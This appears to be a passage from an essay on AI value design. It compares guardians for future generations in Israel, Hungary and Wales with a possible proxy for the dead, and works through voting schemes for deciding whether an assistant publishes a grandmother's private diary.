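Proxies for the dead would spare designers from having to predict 109 billion votes. Several countries have appointed guardians for future generations, who cannot be consulted either. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes most such institutions as relying on advocacy and reporting instead of binding powers.

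Israel gave its guardian an unusually strong position. Rose and Hoffmann (2026) describe the role in *Democratic Governance for the Future*. Shlomo Shoham, appointed for five years as parliament's Commissioner for Future Generations, reviewed draft laws and could decide how long he needed for each review, which let him delay a bill. He once informally threatened such a delay to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools. But he avoided using the power aggressively, because a simple majority in parliament could change the law that created his office. Parliament left the post vacant after his term ended in 2006 and abolished the office in 2010.

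Hungary's ombudsman for future generations had a staff of 35 and could suspend environmentally harmful regulations while their legality was under review. In 2011 Viktor Orbán's government used its two-thirds majority to place the ombudsman under another commissioner, and the office lost its independence.

Wales has had a future generations commissioner since 2016. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, ministers appoint the commissioner after consulting the Welsh parliament. Public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations or give reasons for refusing. The Caerphilly Observer reports that Mick Antoniw, a former minister, thinks the commissioner has few if any powers to hold public bodies to account.

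The three offices show that a guardian is vulnerable when the people it restrains can change its powers. An AI company that appointed a guardian for the dead could just as easily replace one who drove away customers. Three cases are too few, however, to show that strong guardians fail and weak ones last.

A guardian for the dead could sometimes read what they had written, but would have a harder job in other ways. Shoham tried to leave future people as many choices as possible, for example by preserving supplies of drinking water, rather than specify what they would want. The dead have no choices left to make, so their guardian would have to say what they wanted. Hungary's ombudsman could also argue that protecting the environment served both living and future people, whereas keeping an old diary secret may benefit nobody alive.

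Baum asks who should hold such a proxy, and the answer matters more if the proxy comes with votes. A guardian who cast an equal vote for every dead person would control 93% of the votes, so anyone who wanted to decide the outcome would only have to influence that one appointment. It would be safer to give the guardian the right to comment and demand reasons, but not to vote.

### What the assistant would do with the diary

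If only living people had votes, the assistant would follow whatever rule they wanted for notes like the grandmother's. The result could depend on how the system combined their views. Suppose out of every 100 people, 20 care a great deal about respecting such notes and 80 would slightly prefer to be able to read the diaries. If each person counts equally, the grandson can publish. If votes are weighted by how strongly people care, and the 20 care ten times as much as the others, they win 200 to 80.

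Equal votes would give the grandmother one vote in about 117 billion. The system would have to estimate what people thought about private papers, although most of them never owned any. It might infer that they wanted the head of the family to decide. If the grandson was the head, the system would then instruct the assistant to publish the diary, leaving the grandmother without protection under the design that gave the dead the most power.

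Fading votes would leave the general rule mostly to the living and the recently dead. If the family also used them for its own decision, though, the fading would oddly make no difference here. The grandson would rather publish the diary than seal it, and his aunt would rather seal it. If the grandmother died 20 years ago, a half-life of 30 years leaves her 0.63 of a vote, which breaks the tie in favour of sealing, but a hundredth of a vote would also break it. If burning the diary is an option too, her vote, however small, keeps the family in a cycle where each option loses to one of the others.

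A guardian couldn't read every request that reached an assistant, so it would have to issue general guidance. Under that guidance, the assistant might point out the note and ask the grandson why he wants to override it. On the Welsh model, the developer would have to adopt the guidance or explain why it refused. A guardian with Shoham's power to delay could require the assistant to wait for a review before putting the book on sale.

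If the system protected recorded wishes, the assistant could transcribe the pages and edit them for the family, because the grandmother objected only to publication, but it would decline to put the book up for sale. Her wish that her grandchildren marry within her church would have no effect. If she had left no note, the assistant would do everything the grandson asked.

The designers would still need to decide how long such protection lasts, as lawmakers have done for other kinds of control after death. They would also need to decide when something else matters more. For example, if the grandmother had written down where a missing neighbour was buried, few people would want that kept from his family because of her note.
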